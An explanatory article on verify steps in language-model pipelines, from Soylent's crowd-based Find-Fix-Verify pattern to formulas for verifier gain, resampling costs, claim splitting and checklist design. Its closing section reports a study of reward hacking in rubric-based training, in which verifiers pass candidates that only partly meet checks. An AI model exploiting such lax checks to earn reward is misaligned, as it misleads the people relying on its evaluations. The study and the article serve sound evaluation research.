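# Verification stages in language-model pipelines and the problem of self-checking

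## What a verify step is and where it comes from

A verify step is a stage in a multi-step process that checks what an earlier stage produced before anyone relies on it. In software built on large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text on request), the step is usually another request to a model, asking whether the summary, answer or code from an earlier request is right. Developers call such a chain of requests a pipeline. Crowdsourcing systems, which split a job into small paid tasks for strangers on the internet, had a checking stage before large language models existed, and their designers gave the checking to different people from the ones who had done the work. In a model pipeline, the same model often does both jobs and may miss its own errors.

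*Soylent* (Bernstein, Little and colleagues, 2010) describes an add-in for Microsoft Word that sent editing work to people. When a writer selected a passage and pressed a button, the program posted small jobs on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where workers do short tasks for a few cents each. One command, Shortn, cut a passage to about 85% of its length. Another, Crowdproof, corrected spelling, grammar and style.

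The raw work was not good enough to show to a writer. After 2,256 tasks involving 8,809 workers, the team's rule of thumb was that roughly 30% of the results from open-ended tasks were poor. Some workers did as little as would earn the payment. One of them, given an error-filled paragraph about *Of Mice and Men*, corrected only the spelling of "comradeship". The team noted in a later version of the paper, which Kittur (2015) introduced, that this was the only word the worker's browser would have underlined. Other workers did too much. One who had to reword a phrase supplied ten synonyms in a row and left the sentence ungrammatical. Workers also added errors, shortening the novel's title to *Of Mice* and calling the book a movie. Such errors compound when one worker's output becomes the next worker's input.

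### Find, Fix, Verify

The team split each edit among three groups of workers, in a pattern they called Find-Fix-Verify. Their diagram shows the pattern applied to a short passage that opens "Soylent is a prototype crowdsourced word processing interface". The next sentence of the passage begins "It focuses on three main tasks".

In the Find stage, ten workers read the paragraph, and each marks at least one area they think could be shortened without changing the meaning. The program keeps an area if at least 20% of the workers marked it. Here it keeps the area around "is a prototype".

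In the Fix stage, five workers see that stretch highlighted. They can read the whole paragraph but can edit only the part around the highlight, so an over-eager worker can't rewrite the rest. Each proposes a shorter wording and votes on whether the stretch could be cut entirely. The diagram shows three proposals. One drops "is" and adds a comma to merge the two sentences, one makes "prototype" plural, and one adds the word "test".

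In the Verify step, the program shuffles the proposals and shows them to five new workers (the general pattern asks for three to five), with colour and strikethrough marking each change from the original. For Shortn, each worker must choose at least one rewrite with significant style errors and at least one that significantly changes the meaning. A careful voter would flag the plural for style and "test" for meaning. A majority vote removes a rewrite, which leaves "Soylent, a prototype crowdsourced word processing interface, focuses on three tasks", at eleven words, down from fourteen. Voters must flag something even when all the rewrites are sound, but the majority rule should limit the harm, since stray flags will seldom fall on the same rewrite.

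The program did not let people who had written a fix for a paragraph vote in that paragraph's Verify stage, so that no one could vote for their own work. The stage accounted for $0.38 of the $1.41 average cost of shortening a paragraph.

### The errors that survived

A review of all 126 rewrites from the test of Shortn found that 37 were ungrammatical. The Verify voters removed 19 of these and let 18 through, and they also removed 15 grammatical rewrites. They were therefore wrong on 33 rewrites, or about 26% (the paper prints 137 as the divisor, but its percentage fits 126), which is nearly as often as the writers had made grammatical errors. The vote still helped somewhat, since about 20% of the 92 rewrites that passed were ungrammatical, compared with 29% before the vote. Voters may also have been right to reject some of the 15 grammatical rewrites, because they could reject a rewrite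 for changing the meaning, while the review covered only grammar.

Crowdproof's voters instead chose the best correction, and the results were better. Of 62 distinct corrections, 28 were ungrammatical, but the winning ones fixed 29 of the 33 errors that the Find workers had flagged. Bernstein and colleagues took this as a sign that workers are much better at verifying than at writing. The Shortn count does little to support that conclusion, and a group can pick one good correction out of several without being able to recognise every bad one.

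Other errors never reached the voters. The Find stage missed 16 of the 49 errors in the texts that Crowdproof worked on. In one technical text, two workers shortened neighbouring passages, but their edits did not fit together because one cut a parenthetical and the other cut the main phrase. No stage checked the paragraph after the program had combined their edits.

### What different people brought to the check

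Bernstein and colleagues reported no comparison in which workers checked their own fixes, so they were assuming that the ban on self-checking helped. The assumption is reasonable because a stranger checking the text has three advantages over its writer.

The pattern depends on each new worker making errors largely independently of the others. If one worker's mistake is a poor predictor of the next worker's, their agreement is evidence that they are right. The errors were never fully independent, however. In a text by a learner of English, none of the workers could tell that the writer had meant "GUIs" because they did not know what a GUI (a graphical user interface) was. Adding more voters with the same gap in knowledge would not have helped.

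The stranger also has no stake in the draft. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested a similar idea in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*. They asked 237 people to solve five logic puzzles and give a reason for each answer. The participants then reviewed answers and reasons that supposedly came from other people, but for one puzzle the answer and argument were secretly their own. Just under half did not report noticing. Of these, 56% rejected their own argument, and they did so more often when it supported a wrong answer (66%) than when it supported the right one (41%). In a second experiment, the overall rejection rate was 58%. People can evidently see faults in their own reasoning once they stop thinking of it as theirs. But the experimenters had also told these participants that their original answer had been different, so disagreement with the conclusion may explain part of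 the extra care.

Finally, the stranger has no memory of writing the text. A writer knows what a sentence was meant to say and may read that instead of the words on the page. Some proofreading experiments found that people miss more errors in an essay they have just written than in a stranger's, but later experiments found no reliable difference.

### The same step as a model call

Once language models could produce fluent text, researchers began using them in place of crowd workers. *Power-up! What Can Generative Models Do for Human Computation Workflows?* (Allen, He and Gadiraju, 2023) proposed a separate model for each stage of Find-Fix-Verify: one to find the errors, one to repair the text and one to verify the repair. Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues rebuilt Soylent's shortening workflow with models in place of the workers in *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing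 Workflows* (2023).

Suppose a museum has a long catalogue entry for each object and wants a forty-word label for the display case. In the first call, the museum gives a model the entry for a bowl and asks for a label. The model call (or the worker) that produces the output is the generator, and the output is the candidate. According to the entry, a potter in Delft made the bowl around 1680 and a restorer mended it in 1911, but the candidate gives 1911 as the year it was made. The verifier is whatever checks the candidate. It could be a curator, or a few lines of code that count the words, though a word count will not catch a wrong date. Often it is another model call, which can take three forms.

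**Accept or reject.** The verifier receives the entry and the label and checks whether the label states anything that the entry does not support. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) define a verifier this way in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, as a function that takes a problem and a proposed solution and returns 0 or 1. In their experiments, the model produces a chain of reasoning before giving a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". If the museum's verifier rejects the label, the pipeline can have the generator write another.

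A **judge** scores candidates or compares them. The museum might generate two labels and ask a judge which is more accurate. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that sets two attempts at a task side by side and asks for a rating of each from 1 (incorrect) through 10 (borderline) to 20 (correct). Scores let a pipeline rank candidates, but they can tie. Ordinary judges gave tied scores in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a test of how well models carry out computing tasks. The paper reserves "verifier" for a call that confirms correctness in detail and "judge" for one that gives an overall assessment. Treating a judge as one kind of verifier is simpler, since both calls check a candidate.

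**Filter.** A filter discards the candidates it rejects and passes on the rest. The museum could use one call to list twenty facts from the entry, a second to remove those that the entry does not support, and a third to write the label from the rest. Shortn's vote was a filter, and Crowdproof's was closer to a judge.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a commercial code review tool that filters its findings. When a programmer submits a change, several agents (models that work through a task in steps, using tools) look for bugs in parallel, check the reported bugs to remove false alarms and rank the remaining ones by severity. A person still decides whether to approve the change. According to the company, its engineers mark fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. That figure covers only the findings that passed the filter, so it doesn't measure how many real bugs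 the filter removed.

In both the museum's filter and this one, the candidates are small claims instead of a finished product. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, a checker for mathematical proofs with the same structure. One agent proposes errors in a proof and aims to miss nothing, and a second agent classifies each proposed error separately as not real, minor or substantial. One reason the paper gives for the split is that "errors are easier to confirm than to find". The Soylent team had made a similar anecdotal observation about their workers.

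The choice of verifier matters as well as the method. A model family is a group of related models, often in several sizes, such as the Llama3 models. Lu and colleagues treat a base model and its post-trained version, which is further trained to follow instructions or to reason, as separate families because the two often behave very differently. Same-model verification uses one model as both generator and verifier, while cross-family verification uses models from different families.

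The verifier's context also matters. A model's context is all the text it receives in a call, which consists of the instructions, the earlier turns of the conversation, and any files or results the pipeline includes. A new call has a fresh context when it leaves out the conversation that produced the candidate. The museum could ask "Is that label right?" in the conversation that produced the label, or it could open a new call containing only the entry and the label. Both count as same-model verification. For reviewing code, Anthropic's *Best practices* recommends the new call because the reviewer then receives only the change and the criteria, "not the reasoning that produced the change", but it gives no measurements to support this advice.

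### One model in both jobs

Using a fresh context is the closest a model pipeline comes to Soylent's ban on voting for one's own work. It removes the record of writing the candidate, but the trained model still has the same gaps in knowledge and tendencies in interpreting text.

In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) had one model, Claude Opus 4.8, attempt each of several hundred banking, law and consulting tasks ten times. On the 917 points where all ten attempts agreed, the agreed answer was wrong 34% of the time. That figure includes some points that all ten attempts left out, because the researchers counted a shared omission as an agreed answer. Even so, agreement among ten runs of one model was a much weaker sign of correctness than agreement among strangers was meant to be in Soylent. Zhang and colleagues think a model can catch its own errors by comparing several attempts,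 concentrating on one claim at a time, looking things up in the source files and working from a list of known failures. They add that "shared blind spots can persist" when no check touches the claim in question or the evidence cannot settle it.

Which of the crowd's advantages remain when the same model both writes and checks? If the museum's model mistook the year of the repair for the year the object was made, will a second call to that model, given only the entry and the label, get the date right?

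## Working out whether a verify step will pay

The museum can use three numbers to estimate what a second call would gain. The generator's accuracy, p, is the share of labels that are correct before any check. The true acceptance rate, T, is the share of correct labels that the verifier accepts, and the false acceptance rate, F, is the share of wrong labels it accepts. Papers often call T and F the true and false positive rates.

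### The acceptance formula

Suppose the generator writes 1,000 labels and 700 of them are correct, so p is 0.70. A verifier with T = 0.95 accepts 665 of the correct labels. If F is 0.70, it also accepts 210 of the 300 wrong ones, and 76% of the accepted labels are correct. If F is 0.30, only 90 wrong labels get through and the figure rises to 88%. In general, the accuracy of the accepted candidates is

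pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

The top of the fraction is the share of all candidates that are both correct and accepted, and the bottom adds the share that are wrong but accepted. Subtracting p from the fraction gives the verifier gain, a measure that Lu and colleagues introduced in a study of 37 models. In the table below, p stays at 0.70 and T at 0.95 while F changes.

| F | Correct labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Accuracy of accepted labels | Verifier gain | Share of verdicts that are right |
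|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 665 | 285 | 70.0% | 0 points | 68.0% |
| 0.70 | 665 | 210 | 76.0% | 6.0 points | 75.5% |
| 0.30 | 665 | 90 | 88.1% | 18.1 points | 87.5% |
| 0.10 | 665 | 30 | 95.7% | 25.7 points | 93.5% |
| 0 | 665 | 0 | 100% | 30.0 points | 96.5% |

When F equals T, the verifier rejects correct and wrong labels at the same rate, so the accepted labels are no better than the original batch. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, point out that this happens whenever the verdict is independent of correctness. Some algebra makes the condition plain, since the gain is also equal to

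p(1 − p)(T − F) / (pT + (1 − p)F)

If F is higher than T, the step makes the output worse. The gain shrinks as p approaches 1, because there are fewer errors to remove. With T = 0.95 and F = 0.30, a generator that is 95% accurate gains about 3 points. One that is 10% accurate gains 16 points, but about three in four of the accepted answers are still wrong.

For a verifier that already accepts most correct work, reducing F helps more than raising T. If T = 0.95 and F = 0.30, raising T to 1 increases the accuracy of accepted labels from 88.1% to 88.6%, while reducing F by the same 0.05 increases it to 89.9%.

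The last column of the table shows why the share of right verdicts is a poor measure of a verifier. The useless verifier in the top row is right 68% of the time because most labels are correct and it accepts nearly everything. If the generator were 95% accurate, a verifier that accepted every label unread would be right 95% of the time. One remedy is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct labels accepted and the share of wrong labels rejected. A verifier that accepts everything scores 50% on this measure, whatever the generator's accuracy.

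In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers to problems in maths, general knowledge and reasoning, and measured the results using balanced accuracy. They found that a verifier's T rose as the problems became easier, while its F depended heavily on which model had written the answers. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. In the cases the team examined, weak generators contradicted themselves, while strong ones made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it.

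That change raises F from 0.32 to 0.83. With p = 0.70 and T = 0.95, the gain would fall from about 17 points to 3. A museum that upgrades its generator therefore needs a new estimate of F, even if it keeps the same verifier.

### Filtering and resampling

The formula describes a filter, which checks each candidate only once. Many pipelines instead resample, generating new answers until the verifier accepts one. This can give quite different results from filtering.

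Suppose a generator always answers one question correctly and always answers another incorrectly. The verifier accepts every correct answer (T = 1) and half of the wrong ones (F = 0.5). With 100 attempts at each question, filtering keeps 100 correct answers and 50 wrong ones, so accuracy rises from 50% to 67%. But if the pipeline resamples until the verifier accepts an answer, it accepts a correct answer to the first question immediately and eventually accepts a wrong answer to the second, so accuracy stays at 50%. Filtering did better only because it discarded half of the wrong answers without replacing them.

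For resampling, the formula holds one question at a time, which is how Dorner and colleagues derive it. To predict the result for a set of questions of mixed difficulty, a designer has to apply it to each question and average the results. A single calculation with the overall p is accurate only when the questions are similarly hard for the generator. Lu and colleagues treat this overall figure as the limit that resampling approaches. That is too optimistic for a set with both very easy and very hard questions, although their measure did track the actual gains from resampling across pairs of models.

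Real tasks can be nearly as uneven as the two-question example. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured the relevant rates for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They used the tests that come with each task as the verifier, and a larger set of tests to determine which programs were correct. The model was right 87% of the time on the easy tasks, which made up 58% of the set, and 13% on the hard ones. The verifier accepted all the correct programs and a quarter of the wrong ones.

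With those rates, 56% of programs are correct before any check. Filtering raises this to 84%, but about a third of the attempts yield nothing. Resampling until acceptance gives 96% on the easy tasks and 37% on the hard ones, or 72% overall. The verifier improves accuracy in both cases, but applying the formula to the whole set predicts a gain of 28 points from resampling, when the actual gain is 16.

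Zhou and colleagues avoid this mistake in their measurements. They draw 64 answers to each problem, compute the share of accepted answers that are correct, and only then average across problems. If the verifier rejects all 64, they use the generator's unfiltered accuracy for that problem.

### What the step costs

A filter adds one verifier call per candidate. Resampling adds more, because each rejection leads to another generator call and another check. Dorner and colleagues show that the average number of attempts per accepted answer is 1 / (pT + (1 − p)F). For the museum's stricter verifier, with F = 0.30, that is 1.3 attempts, or about 2.6 calls instead of one. In the HumanEval example, an easy task takes 1.1 attempts and a hard one 2.9, so resampling uses the most calls on the tasks where its accepted answers are least reliable.

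The step also adds delay. A verifier that reads the finished candidate can't start until the generator is done, and a retry can't start until the verifier has rejected the previous attempt. Dorner and colleagues note that resampling has practical drawbacks, including that attempts are hard to run in parallel and that a designer controls the budget only indirectly, through the strictness of the verifier.

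The verifier also rejects some correct work. In the museum's 1,000 labels, with F = 0.30, the filter stops 210 wrong labels and throws away 35 correct ones, which seems a good trade. If the generator were 95% accurate and the verifier unchanged, the filter would stop 35 wrong labels and throw away about 48 correct ones, so more than half of its rejections would be mistakes.

Whether that is acceptable depends on the stakes. Let c be the harm done by a wrong answer that gets through, v the value of a correct answer, and k the cost of checking one candidate. A filter that discards its rejects pays if

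(1 − p)(1 − F)c > p(1 − T)v + k

With the 95% generator, the verify step is worthwhile only if a wrong label does at least about 1.4 times as much harm as a correct label does good, even if the calls are free. For labels in a display case, the ratio could be above or below that. It can be far higher in software, where an undetected bug may give attackers a way in, as Stroebl and colleagues note. The loss on the right-hand side shrinks if a curator reviews the rejected labels instead of discarding them, but then the curator's time must be counted too.

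The money spent on a verify step might instead buy a better generator. Zhou and colleagues compared two sizes of Google's Gemma2 model on maths problems of moderate difficulty and found the larger one 10.3 points more accurate. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap was 2.5 points. In their experiments, verification helped most with weak to medium-strength generators, which make enough errors for a filter to matter and whose errors are easy to spot. A verify step therefore looks most worthwhile with a cheap generator, provided the verifier costs no more than upgrading the generator would.

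### Is checking easier than solving?

This arithmetic takes T and F as given. People usually expect a good T and a low F because checking an answer seems easier than producing one. Sudoku is the standard example. In the four-by-four version, every row, column and two-by-two box must contain each of the numbers 1 to 4. Verifying a filled grid takes twelve short checks and a comparison with the printed clues, while solving the puzzle may require trying many combinations.

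Some tasks are no easier to check than to do. Wei (2025) notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. Even when a quick check exists, the language model has to be able to carry it out.

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic measurement of this difference in language models. They define the generation-verification gap as the accuracy of a model's answers after a verifier has filtered or reweighted them, minus the accuracy before. When the verdict is accept or reject, this gap is the verifier gain calculated question by question. They drew 128 answers per question from base models in several families and mostly had each model check its own answers. They tried several forms of verdict,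 such as a score from 1 to 10 with written reasoning.

In Song and colleagues' test on 288 four-by-four sudokus, the short check helped only the largest models. Qwen-2 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) solved about 2% of the puzzles or fewer, and checking their own answers made practically no difference. The 72-billion-parameter version solved 8.8% without checking and almost 26% when it checked its own answers. Song and colleagues suggest that the smaller models lacked the reasoning to apply the rules, and that most models had seen worked checks of maths problems in training but not of sudokus. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it.

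Factual questions showed the opposite pattern. On 3,610 trivia questions from the Natural Questions dataset, the 72-billion-parameter model answered 41% correctly, but no Qwen-2 model gained as much as one point from checking its answers. Song and colleagues had predicted this. If a model has learned who won an election, it can give the name, and if it hasn't, it has nothing to check a name against. Lu and colleagues found a similar split between logical and factual tasks in newer models.

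People often recognise a name they couldn't have recalled, and language models can do this too. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. During training, they repeatedly asked each model to name the cure, to confirm the right one and to reject a wrong one. The models learned to judge proposed answers before they could produce the right one. This gap usually closed with more training, but reopened when the models were then trained on unrelated facts, because they lost the ability to produce an answer faster than the ability to recognise it.

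The same thing happens in large commercial models with facts that appear only moderately often in print. GPT 5.4 was right half the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When judging proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. With p = 0.50, T = 0.80 and F = 0.12, the formula predicts that 87% of accepted scores would be correct. The models could both produce and recognise widely published facts, such as recent stock-market closing prices, so a verify step had little to add. They could neither produce nor recognise many lottery numbers.

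A recall check may help with facts that a model has half learned, but the gain in a pipeline will probably be smaller than the 87% suggests. The researchers made up the false scores in that test, whereas a pipeline's verifier has to judge the generator's own wrong answers, which will often be the ones that a similar model finds most plausible. Davidson and colleagues have some evidence that plausible errors are harder to reject. When they asked which song held a given place in the American singles chart in a given week, models were worse at rejecting the song that had held that place a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. Song and colleagues tested models on their own wrong answers and found almost no gain, though with much older models. Letting the models reason for longer did not improve their checking overall.

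*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* (2026) provides more direct evidence against the premise. It compared how accurately models solve tasks with how accurately they judge proposed solutions to the same tasks. Models from several families were often worse at judging, and this held for multiple-choice reasoning, programming and multi-step problems. This is striking because a verifier can expect to be right half the time by guessing on an even mix of correct and incorrect solutions, while a guessed program will almost never work.

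A verify step can still help on those tasks, even if the verifier is less accurate than the generator, as long as T is higher than F. Suppose a model solves 90% of the problems and, as a verifier, accepts 85% of correct answers (T = 0.85) and 40% of wrong ones (F = 0.40). Its verdicts are right only 82.5% of the time, but 95% of the answers it accepts are correct, a gain of 5 points.

The kinds of mistakes the models made are more worrying for a designer than their overall accuracy. The models were better at accepting correct solutions than at rejecting wrong ones, so F, the rate that most affects the accuracy of accepted work, was the weaker of the two. They also tended to miss a small error in an otherwise correct solution. The museum's label has this kind of error, a single wrong date among correct details. The models judged more accurately when the prompt gave them explicit criteria,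 so the museum might get better results by asking whether the date on the label is the year the potter made the bowl, rather than whether the label is correct.

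## Deciding what the verifier should check

A verifier asked only "Is this label good?" has to use its own idea of a good label. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured what such a verifier can miss, using 72 reports on the security of 12 simulated cloud systems. A third of the reports were correct, and each of the others had one planted flaw. Three Claude models compared every report with a full inventory of the system and gave an overall verdict. All three accepted every correct report. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 also accepted all 12 reports that left out a main weakness, and the other two models accepted ten and nine of them. The missing item was in the inventory, but the instruction didn't tell the models to look for omissions.

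Asking for a score doesn't define the standard for passing either. When the models rated the reports from 1 to 5 and only a 5 counted as a pass, Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 12.5% of the correct reports and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 79%, mostly because they differ in how readily they give top marks.

### From failures to checks

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had the same difficulty with a much older model, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. They surveyed 107 papers on crowdsourcing and on chains of model calls, then used the model to rebuild three crowd workflows: one that sorts items into categories, Soylent's text-shortening workflow, and one that writes short stories. In all three, they replaced or supplemented broad questions about quality with narrow checks.

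The team decided what to check by reading intermediate outputs and noting what went wrong. Soylent's voters had looked for bad grammar and changes in meaning. The model's grammar was mostly fine, but it proposed cuts to phrases that were not in the text, returned rewrites that were no shorter than the original, and altered quotations, which a crowd worker knows to leave alone without being told. The team added a check for each of these faults. Designers who start from a list of checks made for human work may therefore need to add some and remove others.

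The next step is to phrase each fault as a yes-or-no question. In the original story workflow, crowd workers voted for the best suggestion for improving a draft. The model's suggestions were often generic ("Add more detail to the story") or repeated earlier ones, so the team added three filters before the vote. These checked that a suggestion differed from earlier suggestions and from two stock generic ones, that the story did not already contain the change, and that the text was worded as a suggestion rather than as new story text. The filters removed 43 of 100 suggestions, though that count doesn't show how many of those removals were correct.

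Checks that can be done in code should be. In the sorting workflow, the model's categories were too broad, and prompts asking for narrower ones did not help. The team instead wrote a rule that deleted any category with "and", "or", a comma or a slash in its name, which worked well enough that they didn't need a model call. All three of the added Soylent checks were also code. But a rule can be too crude. One that rejected story edits more than 1.5 times as long as the original threw out many highly descriptive passages and sometimes left no edits at all.

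*AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) automates the choice of checks. It starts from outputs that someone has labelled, for example as correct or incorrect, and searches for a small set of Python checks that together reproduce the labels. On tasks such as maths, coding and following instructions, the search improved predictions over the checks a model first wrote by up to 55 points on F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms. Many criteria have no obvious translation into code, though. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a model that was supposed to match 75 evaluation criteria with code checks matched none of them.

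The remaining checks go to a model, which gets only the context each check needs. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that their checks got worse when the prompt included several earlier suggestions, or the entire story when it wasn't needed. They expected this advice to need revisiting as models improved.

Even after all this, the team found it hard to get the model to judge whether an edit had changed a sentence's meaning, because the answer depends on which parts of the meaning matter. This observation and several of the others were anecdotal. The team compared whole workflows with single prompts, so their measurements don't isolate what the checks contributed. The procedure is best treated as sensible design advice, and the particular faults as those of one old model.

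### One label, ten checks

Suppose the catalogue entry for the museum's bowl (Delft, around 1680, with a repair in 1911) also says that the bowl is earthenware with a blue ship on its side, that the repair was to the rim, and that the museum bought the bowl in 1934. The generator writes this label:

> A potter in Delft made this charming bowl in 1911. The blue ship on its side copies one on a Chinese porcelain dish. The museum bought the bowl in 1934, and a restorer later mended the rim.

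The museum knows from earlier failures that the generator tends to write too much, invent years and forget to name the material. The first three checks below test for those faults. The other seven come from splitting the label into separate factual claims. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) gives rules for this: each claim should contain one fact and make sense by itself, the split should lose no information, and opinions do not need checking. The verifier therefore does not check the word "charming" in the label.

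| Check | Verifier | Input | Pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label has at most forty words | Program | Label | Yes (37) |
| Every year on the label appears in the entry | Program | Label, entry | Yes |
| The label names the bowl's material | Model | Label, material | No |
| A potter in Delft made the bowl | Model | Claim, entry | Yes |
| The potter made the bowl in 1911 | Model | Claim, entry | No |
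| The bowl has a blue ship on its side | Model | Claim, entry | Yes |
| The ship copies one on a Chinese porcelain dish | Model | Claim, entry | No |
| The museum bought the bowl in 1934 | Model | Claim, entry | Yes |
| A restorer mended the rim | Model | Claim, entry | Yes |
| The restorer mended the rim after the museum bought the bowl | Model | Claim, entry | No |

The program that looks up the years passes the label because 1911 appears in the entry as the year of the repair. Finding the error requires checking the claim itself. However, listing the label's claims would never reveal the missing material.

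### Splitting a text into claims

Claim splitting became widely known through Min et al. (2023), in *FActScore*. They break a text into atomic facts, which are short statements of one piece of information each, and compute the share that a chosen source supports:

score = supported facts / all facts

The museum's label scores 4/7, or 57%. ChatGPT's texts scored 58% in the original study. This percentage is useful for comparing models, but the museum can't print a label that is 57% right, so its filter should reject the label if any claim fails.

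*CREDENCE* (2026) explains why splitting statements should help. When a verifier judges a three-part statement as a whole, strong evidence for two parts can outweigh a contradiction of the third. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports similar errors, in which statements the model had failed to split passed on partial evidence.

The measured benefits have been less impressive. *MiniCheck* (2024) found almost no change in GPT-4's accuracy when it checked claims in pieces, at two to four times the cost. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, offer a reason. They split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims, and annotators marked the news passages that bore on each one. The model Qwen3-14B then judged whether each rumour was true, with these F1 scores:

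| What the model received | Matched passages for each claim | All the evidence repeated for each claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with the annotators' verdicts | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Claims with Qwen3-14B's own verdicts | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Claims without verdicts | 0.55 | 0.58 |

Without splitting, the score was 0.56. The score clearly improved only when the model had both the matched passages and the right answer for every claim, which no real pipeline has. When the model relied on its own verdicts, the matched passages gave a smaller gain that varied a lot between runs, and repeating all the evidence made the result much worse. A museum that splits its labels should therefore give the verifier the sentence from the entry that bears on each claim, which is easy when the entry is short but harder when the source is a whole archive.

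Splitting can also introduce errors before any checking starts. *VetScore* (2026), which checks long answers to veterinary questions, reports faults in 11 of 120 manually reviewed splits, including small shifts of meaning and pronouns with nothing to refer to. Most were minor, and correcting them barely changed the scores. Splitting did more harm in *Think Right, Not More* (2025), where breaking numerical claims into sub-questions lowered accuracy, mainly because some of the questions led the model away from the point.

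Which text a verifier splits into claims affects which errors it catches. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, gave judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate, and had them decide whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partly or not at all. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with several correct answers, half of the candidates left out half of the reference's answers. Judges that split the candidate into claims were 7 to 16 points less accurate than judges with a general rubric that mentioned completeness. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers when it split the candidate, because every claim in them was true, but 87% when it split the reference and looked for each piece in the candidate. For common misconceptions, where the fault is a false statement, splitting the candidate worked at least as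 well as the rubric.

Zhang made the incomplete answers by removing content mechanically, so splitting the reference was almost the same as finding what was missing. On more natural answers written by a model, that method flagged most of the supposedly complete ones as incomplete. This problem would be extreme for the museum, because a forty-word label has to leave out most of the entry. The museum needs to check each label for a short list of required facts, such as the material, rather than for everything in the entry.

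### What belongs on a checklist

A rubric is a set of marking criteria, and a checklist is a rubric made of yes-or-no questions. Designers often have a model write one. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) tested six methods of generating checklists, using eight models as judges. They applied a checklist only where a judge had given inconsistent answers without one. When judges chose the better of two responses, results improved by a statistically significant amount in 20 of the 48 combinations of method and judge. There was no statistically significant improvement when judges scored single responses. No method was best throughout.

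Asgari and colleagues found that what the checks required mattered much more than which model applied them. On their security reports, six handwritten checks accepted 96% of the correct reports and rejected every flawed one. Twelve checks written by Claude Opus 5.5 also rejected every flawed report, but accepted only 4% of the correct ones. Most of the mistaken rejections came from requirements that were not part of the task, such as advice on how to fix a weakness. Changing the model that applied the checks changed the results by only a few points.

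Long lists of checks are risky even when each check is reasonable. If a candidate must pass ten checks, and each independently fails 5% of correct candidates, only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of correct candidates get through. Asgari and colleagues saw the harm of longer lists on RAGTruth, a set of model-written answers and summaries that people had labelled for faithfulness to their sources. The last two columns of the table below apply their rates to 1,000 candidates, 700 of them correct.

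| Verifier's instruction | T | F | Correct candidates accepted | Accuracy of accepted candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 0.81 | 0.12 | 564 | 94.0% |
| Three general checks | 0.78 | 0.08 | 543 | 96.0% |
| Ten general checks | 0.41 | 0.05 | 288 | 95.1% |

The verifier did better on both measures with three checks than with ten. Many of the extra rejections with ten checks came from one that forbade any inference beyond the source, although the people who labelled the answers had accepted light inference.

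Asgari and colleagues divide responsibility for each rejection equally among the checks that failed the report. If k checks failed it, each gets 1/k of the credit when the report was flawed, or 1/k of the blame when it was correct. This is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result. Each share equals the chance that a check would be the first to fail the report, and so decide the verdict, if the checks ran in random order. A check must be kept if it is the only one that catches some flawed report, but it can be removed if it gets blame and never catches a flawed report by itself.

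This requires some candidates with known verdicts, which are also the best material for repairing a list. A different Opus-written list accepted 6% of correct reports. After Opus revised it once using 36 reports marked only "pass" or "fail", it accepted more than 80% and still caught every flaw. The revision also added a question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the inventory. That question is broad, but it can be answered definitely by checking the inventory. It caught all 12 reports with an omission that the check writers had not foreseen, and the handwritten list caught none of them.

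Asking a model to improve a list without such examples made the list worse. After four rounds of review by Opus, the handwritten list accepted only 6% of correct reports in one run and 11% in another, down from 97%. Opus also usually deleted the question about other weaknesses from the repaired list, once calling it vague. Across all the revisions, the reviewing models deleted 186 checks. Of those, 78 had been the only check to catch some flawed report, and 2 had ever helped to reject a correct one. Letting the model only delete or merge checks avoided the damage on this task. All the judges and reviewers were Claude models, so other families may behave differently, but *Agreement Without Alignment* similarly found that clarifying rubrics without human labels made judges agree more with one another but not more with people.

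### When every check passes and the whole is bad

Sometimes the verifier marks a check as met when the candidate has not met it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) collected 53,447 such cases, using three stronger models as the reference. In 36% of them, the check had several parts and the candidate met only some. For example, a label that gives the place but not the date might pass the check "gives the place and date". In 35%, the verifier inferred something that the text did not state. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. A stronger verifier made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, but in similar proportions. The first kind is the easiest to prevent, by checking the place and the date separately.

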